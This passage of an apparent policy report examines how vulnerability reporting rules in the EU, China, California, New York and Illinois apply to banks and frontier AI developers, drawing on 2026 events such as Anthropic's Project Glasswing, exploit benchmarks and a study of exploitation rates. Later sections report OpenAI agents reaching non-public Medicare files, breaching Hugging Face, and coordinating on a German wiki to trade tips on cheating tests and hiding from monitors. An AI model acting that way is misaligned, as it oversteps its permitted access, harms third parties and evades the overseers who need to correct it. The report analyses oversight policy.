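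A European intelligence service could still misuse a report of an exploited flaw. It would learn in general terms how a successful attack worked, possibly months before a patch was available. But another attacker would already be using the flaw, the vendor would be warning its customers, and several governments would normally know about it. The Chinese rule, by contrast, can give one government knowledge of a flaw while foreign users have no warning.

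The Tech Accord feared that a European reporting rule would encourage less careful governments to copy it. China was not following the EU's example, since its rule took effect a year before the Commission proposed the Act. Other governments might still cite the EU to justify demanding reports, and could leave out the requirement for evidence of exploitation. That small change to the wording would greatly increase what they collect.

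A company that sells in both the EU and China must follow both sets of rules, even if one is safer. It must report an unexploited flaw to the Chinese ministry within two days, while EU authorities may not learn of the flaw until someone exploits it. If Chinese state hackers used the report to mount an attack and the company found evidence of it, the company would then have 24 hours to send EU authorities a first warning.

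## Flaws found by AI in 2026 and what attackers did with disclosures

The reporting rules in the EU and China are designed for companies that learn of their flaws a few at a time. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave selected firms a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that finds flaws faster than people can fix them. Those firms soon knew of thousands of serious flaws that were not yet public. They also began to publish many more flaws than before, which made it possible to check whether attackers used them.

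### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched the program, Project Glasswing, on 7 April. Its partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, could use the model to search their own code and open-source software for flaws. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because it can also write working attacks. According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

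Anthropic published totals like these but few details. By convention, people who find a flaw publish its details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Few patches existed in May, so outsiders could not check the figure of 10,000. The program grew by about 150 organisations in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Repairs were especially slow in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects and hired six security firms to check the results. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write patches. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 flaws rated high or critical in severity that Anthropic had reported.

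By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Many of those reports were recent, but *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that Anthropic had already reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those early reports, 967 of the flaws would still have had no known patch 164 days later. Some were probably false alarms or duplicates, because Anthropic had sent most of the early reports without an independent check, at the maintainers' request. Maintainers also fix some flaws without announcing it. Still, hundreds of real flaws probably stayed open for more than five months.

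### Minor flaws in banks

CNA, citing unnamed sources, reported in May that Mythos was uncovering several hundred to thousands of flaws rated low to moderate at large US banks. The banks sometimes had to fix flaws in days that they might previously have left for weeks, and they might have to take systems offline more often to do it. They also shared what they learned with smaller banks without access to the model. The European Central Bank asked for its action plans two months later.

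The same sources told CNA that the model was expert at combining several low-risk flaws into a high-risk one. This is a problem for reporting rules based on severity. An Australian bank with 300 low-rated flaws might report none of them to APRA, although three or four together could let an intruder reach customers' payment files. If a regulator's list of those flaws named the systems, it would also be more useful to a thief than the ratings suggest. A count by category would give the thief much less to combine.

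### Proving a finding without publishing it

On launch day, over 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched. Anthropic wanted to keep these flaws secret but still show that it had found them. That day, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published cryptographic hashes of some unreleased reports in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They promised to publish each report within 135 days of telling the affected party about the flaw.

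A hash is the kind of cryptographic fingerprint that could also help bank examiners detect edited documents. Anthropic later set up a public ledger of hashes, which had 7,349 entries by 2 November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how an entry works:

1. Anthropic describes the flaw in a document with a fixed layout. It includes the project, the type of flaw, its location in the code, the severity, technical details and steps to reproduce it.
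2. Anthropic puts the document through SHA-3-512, a standard public function that turns any file into a 512-bit number. It publishes that number, the hash, with a date.
3. After reporting the flaw to the maintainer, Anthropic adds the severity, the status and the date of discovery to the entry.
4. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic reveals the project and the type of flaw, and normally publishes the whole document.
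5. Anyone can then download the document, compute its hash and compare it with the one in the ledger. If Anthropic had changed a single comma, the two would differ.

An entry on the disclosure scale starts as little more than one item in a count. It reaches level 1 once Anthropic has reported the flaw and level 4 when the document appears.

A match proves that the document has not changed since the hash became public, because nobody can feasibly write a different document with the same hash. It does not prove when Anthropic found the flaw. The ledger's commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic warns that they can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. A date is convincing only if someone else saved a copy at the time. Coopersmith did this for the May totals by posting them to a public mailing list, though that message does not record the individual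 hashes. A regulator could do it more thoroughly by saving the checksum that Anthropic publishes with each update.

Readers also cannot tell from a ledger what its owner left out. About three weeks after the launch, Garrity noted in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the ledger lacked the one flaw Anthropic had publicly identified by number in April. That flaw was on the dashboard by November. The flaws that partners find in their own products are a larger gap, because the underlying policy, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, covers flaws that Anthropic itself discovers, and the ledger is for open-source software. A bank supervisor could not use the ledger to check the banks' backlogs.

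Garrity also counted ten flaws past Anthropic's 90-day deadline but still undisclosed, and found the policy unclear about which deadline applied. Delaying disclosure protects users if there is no patch, but outsiders cannot check a hash until the document it was computed from is available.

A dishonest firm could publish hashes of several contradictory reports and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right. Anthropic makes this harder by never removing a hash, so entries for unrevealed reports stay visible. But if Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing the report, outsiders see only the hash and date. They cannot tell whether the report was a false alarm or described a flaw that someone preferred to hide, though a supervisor with the power to demand the document could.

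Suppose that on 2 March our bank sends its supervisor a hash of the tester's report on the faulty password-reset page. A thief who steals the hash learns nothing about the page. If the bank claims in June that it learned of the flaw only in May, the supervisor can ask for the report and show that the bank already had it in March. That could settle a dispute over a reporting deadline. But the hash does not show whether the flaw is serious or fixed, so the supervisor would still need a level 2 record with a category and due date. This method would also not catch a bank that hides a report and never sends a hash.

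The file must also be hard to guess. If the bank hashed only a category, a severity and a due date, there might be 100 × 4 × 365 = 146,000 possible combinations. A thief could hash them all in about a second and see which one matched. The bank can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file. Anthropic's documents contain too much technical detail for guessing to be practical.

### What attackers did with the extra disclosures

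Companies that publish more flaws could simply be giving attackers more to use. Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London tests this in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, a November 2026 study of about 177,000 flaws that became public between January 2024 and October 2026.

Mosk compared 13 firms that had access to Mythos with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from its models. He compared how much disclosures and attacks changed in each group after April 2026, so any change that affected both groups equally would cancel out. Because the Chinese firms are smaller on average and follow different disclosure rules, he also compared the 13 firms with 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle and Intel. He used this second group only until May because some of its firms may have gained access in June.

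| Change at firms with access | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws published | Up about 120% | Up about 40%, less certain |
| Share exploited within one month | Down 0.9 percentage points from 1.4% | Down 0.6 points from 1.6%, not statistically significant |
| Share exploited within three months | Down 0.8 points from 1.7%, not statistically significant | Down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
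| Number exploited | Too few Chinese cases for a full comparison | No detectable change |

Each firm with access published about 36 more flaws per month than it otherwise would have, compared with an earlier average of 29. Most of the additional flaws seem to be new discoveries. The typical delay between reserving an identification number for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, which would be unlikely if the firms were releasing old reports. Flaws credited to the firms' own staff rose from about four per firm per month to 32.

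Repairs did not slow down, at least for the flaws that Mosk could follow. For those reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' reports to vendors, he could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. However, this sample includes only flaws that vendors had fixed and published. The thousands that partners had found but not disclosed may take longer to fix, as those reported to open-source maintainers did.

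Together, the firms with access published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. The share exploited fell largely because the firms published more flaws that attackers did not exploit. For example, if a firm publishes 100 flaws and attackers use two, the share is 2%. Publishing another 100 that attackers ignore lowers the share to 1% without reducing the number of attacks.

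The extra flaws therefore seem to have been ones that attackers were not using and did not start using soon after publication. The estimates are imprecise because so few flaws were exploited. Mosk could rule out a doubling in the number exploited but not a moderate change, and he calls the fall in the share "suggestive rather than established". Attacks on Chinese products also take longer to detect, which weakens that comparison over short periods. The catalogues he used would not include flaws that attackers exploited without anyone noticing.

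The study also covers exploit code, which shows how to use a flaw and often comes from researchers who publish demonstrations. The number of flaws with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds at the firms with access, relative to the large non-Chinese firms. This is more level 4 disclosure, yet the number of exploited flaws did not measurably rise. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws that offer them the most.

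### Why an older study found large increases

Mosk also cites a 2012 study by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras, who found that attacks on a flaw can increase by several orders of magnitude after it becomes public. Three orders of magnitude would mean a thousand times as many attacks.

Both results can be right because the two studies count different things. Bilge and Dumitras studied zero-day attacks, so they started with flaws that someone was already exploiting. Once such a flaw is public, many other attackers can copy the method. Mosk counted each exploited flaw once, however often attackers used it, so the 6.5 exploited flaws a month could have attracted a thousand times as many attacks after publication without changing his result.

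The earlier break-even limit for flaws that attackers already exploit may therefore be too high. It was about 57%, assuming that a leak only doubles the daily chance of exploitation from 1% to 2%. If a thief published the EU's reports on exploited flaws and others copied the attacks, the increase could be much larger. At 10% a day, the limit would fall to about 26%. A spy agency that kept the stolen reports to itself would not lead others to copy the attacks in this way.

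### How much each detail helps

A supervisor choosing between disclosure levels needs to know which details save an attacker the most work. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, gives a rough idea of how much an attacker saves by knowing where a flaw is. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos about 1,000 times on the code, telling each run to concentrate on one file. The whole search cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the most serious flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, though the researchers point out that they could not have known in advance which run would find it.

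A thief who stole a report naming the right file would know where to look. If one run were then enough, the cost of finding the flaw would fall by a factor of about 400, from $20,000 to about $50. But a government or a successful criminal group can already afford $20,000, and might need only the product's name to begin a full search.

For the bank's reset page, this suggests that the biggest step is from level 2 to level 3, where the report names the product. A thief who reads "weak access control" has to guess which of the bank's systems has the problem, but if he reads "our file-transfer server", he knows which one to search. Naming the page as well mostly saves him time and money.

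The benchmark CyberGym tests the value of added detail more directly, by comparing how well an AI system can make a vulnerable program crash at four levels of information. At the lowest level, the system gets only the program's code. Higher levels add a description of the flaw, then a record of the crash, and finally the patch. But even the lowest level gives the system the right program, so CyberGym cannot measure the benefit of hiding the product's name. It also tests only whether the system can cause a crash, which is just a first step towards a break-in.

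Other tests measure how well a model can turn a flaw into a working attack. Carlini and colleagues gave two models the same set of flaws from an older version of Firefox. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. A thief who had a description of a flaw but no steps to reproduce it would usually have failed to build an attack with the older model, but Mythos would bring him much closer to having those steps. Leaving them out of a report therefore protects the firm less than it did a few months earlier.

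It still offers some protection. Mosk gives results from ExploitGym, a benchmark built from 898 real vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview produced working attacks for 157 of them, or about 17%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so for 120, or about 13%. On a second benchmark, ExploitBench, which measures the share of attack goals a model achieves, the scores were:

| Model | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 |
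| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 |

These scores date from mid-2026 and probably understate what the best models can now do. An October notice on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) page offers vetted security professionals a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model with openly available weights, so its developer cannot easily stop criminals from using it. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and a similar Chinese model performed about as well on cyber tasks as US models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap has held, freely available models would have caught up with Mythos Preview by about November 2026. A supervisor should therefore judge a report by the tools attackers may have before the repair is finished. If the repair takes a year, those tools could be much stronger than the ones available when the bank wrote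 its plan.

### From public flaws to confidential reports

None of this evidence measures what happens to confidential reports to regulators. Mosk studied flaws that became public by the thousand, often with a patch, so attackers had many to choose from and users could often protect themselves. A thief with a supervisor's file would have a much shorter list of unfixed flaws and the names of the banks that have them. The benchmarks test AI models in controlled settings, where no security team is trying to stop them.

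The study does help with one assumption in the original break-even example, which gave an unreported flaw a 0.1% daily chance of exploitation, or about 3% a month. Of the flaws that Glasswing firms published in the six months before the launch, only 1.4% were known to have been exploited anywhere within a month of publication. For a typical weakness inside one bank, 0.1% a day is therefore probably too high, although a flaw in an internet-facing reset page may be easier to exploit than most of the published flaws, and some attacks go unnoticed.

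If the true daily chance of attack is 0.02%, and a leaked detailed report still raises it to 2%, the highest acceptable chance of a leak falls from about 4.3% to 0.9%. This is because a faster repair prevents fewer attacks, while a leak does about as much harm as before. For a category-only report that doubles the daily chance of attack if it leaks, the limit stays at about 50%. The case for sending the category and due date therefore depends much less on the assumed daily chance than the case for sending technical detail does.

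Attackers with better models would raise the daily chance again. Several parties already seem to be finding the same flaws. Garrity noticed several ledger entries where the maintainer seemed to have released a patch before Anthropic reported the flaw. Similarly, the company AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it. If two defenders can find the same flaw within months of each other, an attacker with a similar model could find it too, even if no regulator's file leaks.

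## What frontier AI developers must tell regulators about security

Frontier AI developers also have weaknesses in their own systems, and an intruder who exploited one might copy a model's weights. Australian banks must report a serious weakness that they cannot fix soon, but the AI laws of the EU, California and New York do not require developers to do the same. These laws mainly require developers to describe their security in general terms and report serious incidents. The EU's AI regulator can also question a company directly, and it began doing so in August 2026.

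Suppose a developer runs the bank's file-transfer product on a server that holds the weights of a model it sells in the EU and the United States. On 2 November 2026 a tester finds the faulty password-reset page. The logs show no sign that a stranger has used it, and the vendor needs 90 days to write a patch.

### An open weakness under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, an EU law from 2024, sets extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones on the EU market. *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks and to give each such model and its physical infrastructure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". Providers must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

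The faulty page is not a "serious incident" under the Act, which limits that term to malfunctions that lead to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of fundamental rights. Leaving the page open for months might breach the duty to keep the model secure, but the developer does not have to tell the AI Office that the page is open.

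Article 78 of the Act protects any information the AI Office receives. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must protect it with effective cybersecurity measures, and must delete it once they no longer need it. US bank regulators made no commitment in July to delete the files they already hold, so the EU rule is stricter as written. But it sets no deadline for deletion, and the AI Office could reasonably keep records for years to see whether a company keeps missing its repair dates.

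### What the Code of Practice adds

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turned these broad duties into specific commitments on safety and security. The Code is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with Article 55. Most of the relevant providers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

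A signatory sets a security goal specifying the kinds of attackers it intends to withstand, including criminal groups and its own staff, and chooses protections that meet it. Before putting a model on the market, the signatory sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the model report covers the model's characteristics, the signatory's assessment of systemic risks and the measures it has taken against them.

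A model report describes protections rather than gaps, so on the five-level disclosure scale it would usually reveal little more than level 0 about our developer's server. But under the Code, signatories should also include any available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. If the tester's report counted as one of these and contained the exact requests used to take over an account, the AI Office could receive level 4 detail about an open weakness.

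The AI Office gets the model report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. British banks, by contrast, remove server names and commands from their CBEST reports before the regulator sees them. Signatories publish at most a summary of the model report, and only where it helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may leave out details that would weaken their security or reveal commercial secrets.

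If the developer released its last model in October, the tester's findings would come too late for that model's report and might not be included until an update or the next release. Under the Code, signatories should also assess about once a year whether they have kept to their own safety and security framework, and plan remedies where they risk falling short. The AI Office might learn about the server from this assessment, but probably only if the developer saw the page as a sign of a wider failure.

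The Code is much more specific about incidents. The Act contains no number of days for these reports, but the Code sets deadlines that run from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement:

| Serious incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
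| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that the company must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports cover the timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective action, which is roughly level 3.

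If the developer found on 2 November that a stranger had copied the weights through the reset page, its first report would be due by 7 November. It would owe three updates before the patch arrived on 31 January, so the AI Office would hold a fairly detailed account of an unpatched page that at least one attacker already knew about. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies somewhat less reluctant to file.

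### The information requests of August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which seems to be when Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, publicly confirmed the requests.

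Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent requests about security to developers of some of the most advanced models, separately from its requests to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. The AI Office wanted evidence of how the developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked how they protect their physical infrastructure, what access they give outside evaluators, what they did about the evaluators' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

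The Commission did not say at first who had received its binding requests. In October Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic in an interview and said several Chinese firms had also received them, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had hacked outside organisations that summer. The AI Office had judged the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

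The question about evaluators' recommendations is close to a request for remediation status. Suppose an outside evaluator advised our developer in July to block outside access to the file-transfer server, and the developer still hadn't done so in September. An honest answer would reveal an open weakness at level 2, and the AI Office could ask for more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that providers face fines if they ignore a request or give incomplete or misleading information. The fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

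This is the EU's strongest means of learning about an unexploited weakness at an AI developer, but it works only if the AI Office asks the right question at the right time. Answers to an August request would not include a page that a tester found in November.

The AI Office also has to protect the answers it receives. Like the European Central Bank, which holds its banks' action plans, it now holds several leading companies' own accounts of how they guard their most valuable systems. The office is small, and Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of its staff work on AI safety. It still prefers to check compliance through informal dialogues with providers, which may leave fewer written answers to steal.

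### California

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires major AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them (Fortune, 2026). A framework must describe how the company will prevent catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. It must also describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft or unauthorised changes.

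This is level 0 disclosure. Our developer would publish a general account of its security program, which would not have to mention the reset page. It could redact details to protect its security, but it would have to describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

Outsiders can still use a framework to check whether a company keeps its commitments. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a model without the safeguards its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI disputed the group's interpretation of the framework's wording. The group could make the accusation without anyone revealing a technical weakness, but only because the framework contained a commitment specific enough to check.

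A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If someone stole a developer's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would have to report the theft to the EU's AI Office within five days but might not have to report it to California.

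Large developers also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They could mention a weakness that affected this risk, but the law does not require them to list weaknesses. The public cannot obtain these summaries or the incident reports through a records request. The state may share them with other agencies and the federal government after considering the risk to the developer's cybersecurity. From 2027 it will publish anonymised incident totals each year, much as the Bank of England pools its test results.

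### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports. Its definition of an incident largely follows California's, so the unexploited page would not be reportable in New York either. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, a much shorter deadline than California's.

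The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The department also receives banks' yearly compliance filings, so it will know more about unfixed weaknesses at a mid-sized bank than at an AI developer whose model, if stolen, could help an intruder break into that bank.

Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, which begin in 2028. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary by Zhang Ying, notes that the Illinois law covers a model's development as well as its release. The main disclosure duties still begin at release, as in California, but developers must assess the risks of internal use and have an outside auditor check them every year.

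An auditor who examined our developer's server might well find the page. If Illinois received only the auditor's conclusion, it would have roughly the level 0 information that euro-area banks' test attestations contain. A full report could reach level 3, but Illinois would then need to protect a file that would be useful to an attacker.

| Rule | Must the developer report the unexploited page? | Recipient | Disclosure level for the page | Confidentiality |
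|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | No | AI Office | None | Article 78 |
| EU Code, model report | Not directly, but an attached outside review may describe it | AI Office; summary for the public | Usually 0; up to 4 in a review | Article 78; the company can trim the public summary |
| EU information request | Only if a question covers it | AI Office | About 2, or more on request | Article 78 |
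| California, SB 53 | No | Public; Office of Emergency Services | 0 | Redacted framework; reports exempt from records requests |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | Public; Department of Financial Services | 0 | Redacted framework |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Not directly, but an auditor may find it | Auditor, and the state if it sees the findings | 0 to 3, depending on the audit report | Depends on how the state handles audit reports |

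### The Medicare notification

In 2026, a developer had to decide how quickly to tell others about a security problem when no clear rule applied. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines reached non-public files on the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence the agent had accessed anyone's personal Medicare details.

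OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, almost four weeks after the discovery and 84 days after the access. Elsewhere, the same article dates the discovery to July, which would mean OpenAI waited at least 41 days.

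The notice was an email to a public mailbox. Services Australia reported the matter to the national cyber security centre five days later, and the prime minister's office learned of it the following weekend. Albanese told the public on 23 September. He called the delay and the manner of the notice unacceptable.

OpenAI's email began, "We are notifying you of a security vulnerability", and offered to brief the agency's security team, much as an outside researcher would report a finding. But an agent had already used the vulnerability to reach non-public files, so the agency had a security incident. Researchers normally send findings to a public mailbox, which nobody may read for a day or two. News of a break-in should go straight to someone who can act on it.

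The delay also gave other intruders more time. Only Services Australia could repair the portal, and it apparently did not learn of the weakness until about 26 days after OpenAI did. At the daily rates assumed in the earlier example, the chance that someone else exploited the weakness in that time was about 2.6% at 0.1% a day and about 41% at 2% a day.

None of the AI laws would have solved this problem, because they require developers to report to regulators. Even if the EU's five-day deadline had applied, OpenAI would have met it by telling officials in Brussels. Under California's law, any report would have gone to officials in Sacramento. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, OpenAI would have told the Australian agency first.

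OpenAI later accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner and kept the Australian agencies informed. It also disclosed that its models had interacted in unintended ways with services run by two Australian states. By 26 September it had disclosed similar interactions with several US government websites, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described an "extensive and ongoing review" of how its agents had used the internet during training and evaluation.

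### Security incident or research question

OpenAI had already faced criticism for its silence about another episode. From mid-May, its AI agents spent about two months using a dormant German programming wiki as a private message board, where they exchanged tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that they made more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI confirmed its role only after Reuters first reported the episode in early September. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to stay quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

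Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces OpenAI's statement of 5 September in full. OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, "largely as a research question" and reported it in research publications, including the system cards that describe its models. It considered the wiki episode similar to cases it had already shared this way. A fair reading of these two points is that OpenAI kept quiet because the episode was a research finding, though it did not say so explicitly.

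The statement contrasts this with the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI handled as an ordinary security incident. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI said five days later that its own models were responsible. OpenAI says it had found out the day before.

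| Event | When OpenAI learned of it | First known notice to outsiders | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki, from mid-May | Weeks before September; no exact date given | Report to the EU, date withheld | Reuters, early September; OpenAI confirmed on 5 September |
| Medicare portal, 18 June | Mid-August | Email to Services Australia, 10 September | Albanese, 23 September |
| Hugging Face, July | About 20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July |

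OpenAI can reasonably argue that the wiki episode was not a security incident in the usual sense, because anyone could edit the site and there is no evidence that the agents stole anything. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU Code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that this case fits neither category well.

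But the episode also revealed a weakness in OpenAI's own controls. Its agents could reach an outside website and coordinate there for weeks. Agents also coordinated through an OpenAI file-sharing service before the Hugging Face attack. Huxiu reports that, according to outside experts, OpenAI staff noticed unusual communication between agents during testing in May but let the training continue. If so, OpenAI had a security finding about two months before the July attack, and no law required it to tell anyone.

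A system card is a poor way to report such a finding. It usually comes out with a new model, contains no repair date and goes to readers who cannot demand one. A supervisor who had received even a level 2 report in May ("agents can communicate outside the test environment, high severity, open") could have asked in June whether OpenAI had fixed the problem. It is only a guess that this would have prevented the July attack, but asking would have taken very little effort, and a thief would have gained almost nothing from the report.

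California's law might have applied to the wiki. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this. The agents' tips on hiding from monitors come fairly close to that description. But the behaviour must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and messages on an obscure wiki fall far short of showing a risk of 50 deaths. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover these events. If OpenAI did send California a report, the public would have no right to see it.

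OpenAI reported the wiki episode to the European Commission, which confirmed this on 7 September but would not disclose when the report had arrived. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody can judge whether OpenAI acted "without undue delay" unless they know that date. The Commission could publish the date without helping any attacker, and doing so would let outsiders see whether the deadline has any effect.

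Members of the US Congress had less success. After the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and according to Ryan the company refused to answer. Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 9 September asking about related incidents, with answers requested by 24 September. He also called for mandatory independent audits. Unlike a request from the AI Office, a letter from a member of Congress carries no fine for an incomplete answer.

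Reporting deadlines do not help when a developer has not noticed a problem. Outside researchers, rather than OpenAI or a regulator, publicly uncovered the wiki episode. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool and a complaint tool, which could help when employees or customers know more than the company has reported.

### Models that are not yet on the market

Whether the AI Act covered these events at all is disputed. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model it had never released. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack therefore probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules.

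There are two arguments that the Act does cover models still in development. The first is that Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. The second is that the exclusion for research does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into a live website clearly affects the real world. The second argument seems weaker because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not describe an agent that escaped from a test. The first still has to overcome the definition of the models that Article 55 covers.

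The companies and the Commission have so far acted as if at least some of the rules apply. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to the outlet's earlier report that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the Act. The AI Office then sent its security requests. This cooperation does not settle the legal question, because a company may prefer to answer rather than test the limits of the law while its models are in the news.

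Whether Article 55 applies before a model's release matters for security findings because thieves may most want a developer's newest weights. If our developer's server held only a model still in training, the faulty page might fall outside Article 55 until the model's release. California's law at least requires the company to publish an account of how it protects unreleased weights. In the EU, providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

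### What developers share voluntarily

Developers also let government institutes test their models. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a statement published by the OECD, describes work with independent testers and with the US and UK AI safety institutes, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the AI Security Institute, respectively. Neither institute has a regulator's power to require developers to fix weaknesses.

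These tests can give a government early knowledge of an open weakness because its own staff find it. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. This is coordinated vulnerability disclosure with a government agency as the finder. The agency necessarily had level 4 detail, but its record described an open weakness for only about a day. Repairs to a company's network, such as replacing the bank's file-transfer server, can take much longer.

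Voluntary testing usually covers what the developer chooses to show. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits, to investigate. Nolan reports that OpenAI set the terms, which limited the investigation to roughly the week around the breach and to a few days at its offices. The investigation did not cover a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which probably mattered most to anyone worried about stolen weights.

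David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the developer's goodwill for future access. Unlike a CBEST tester, a METR researcher who suspected OpenAI of hiding vulnerable systems would have no US regulator to tell.

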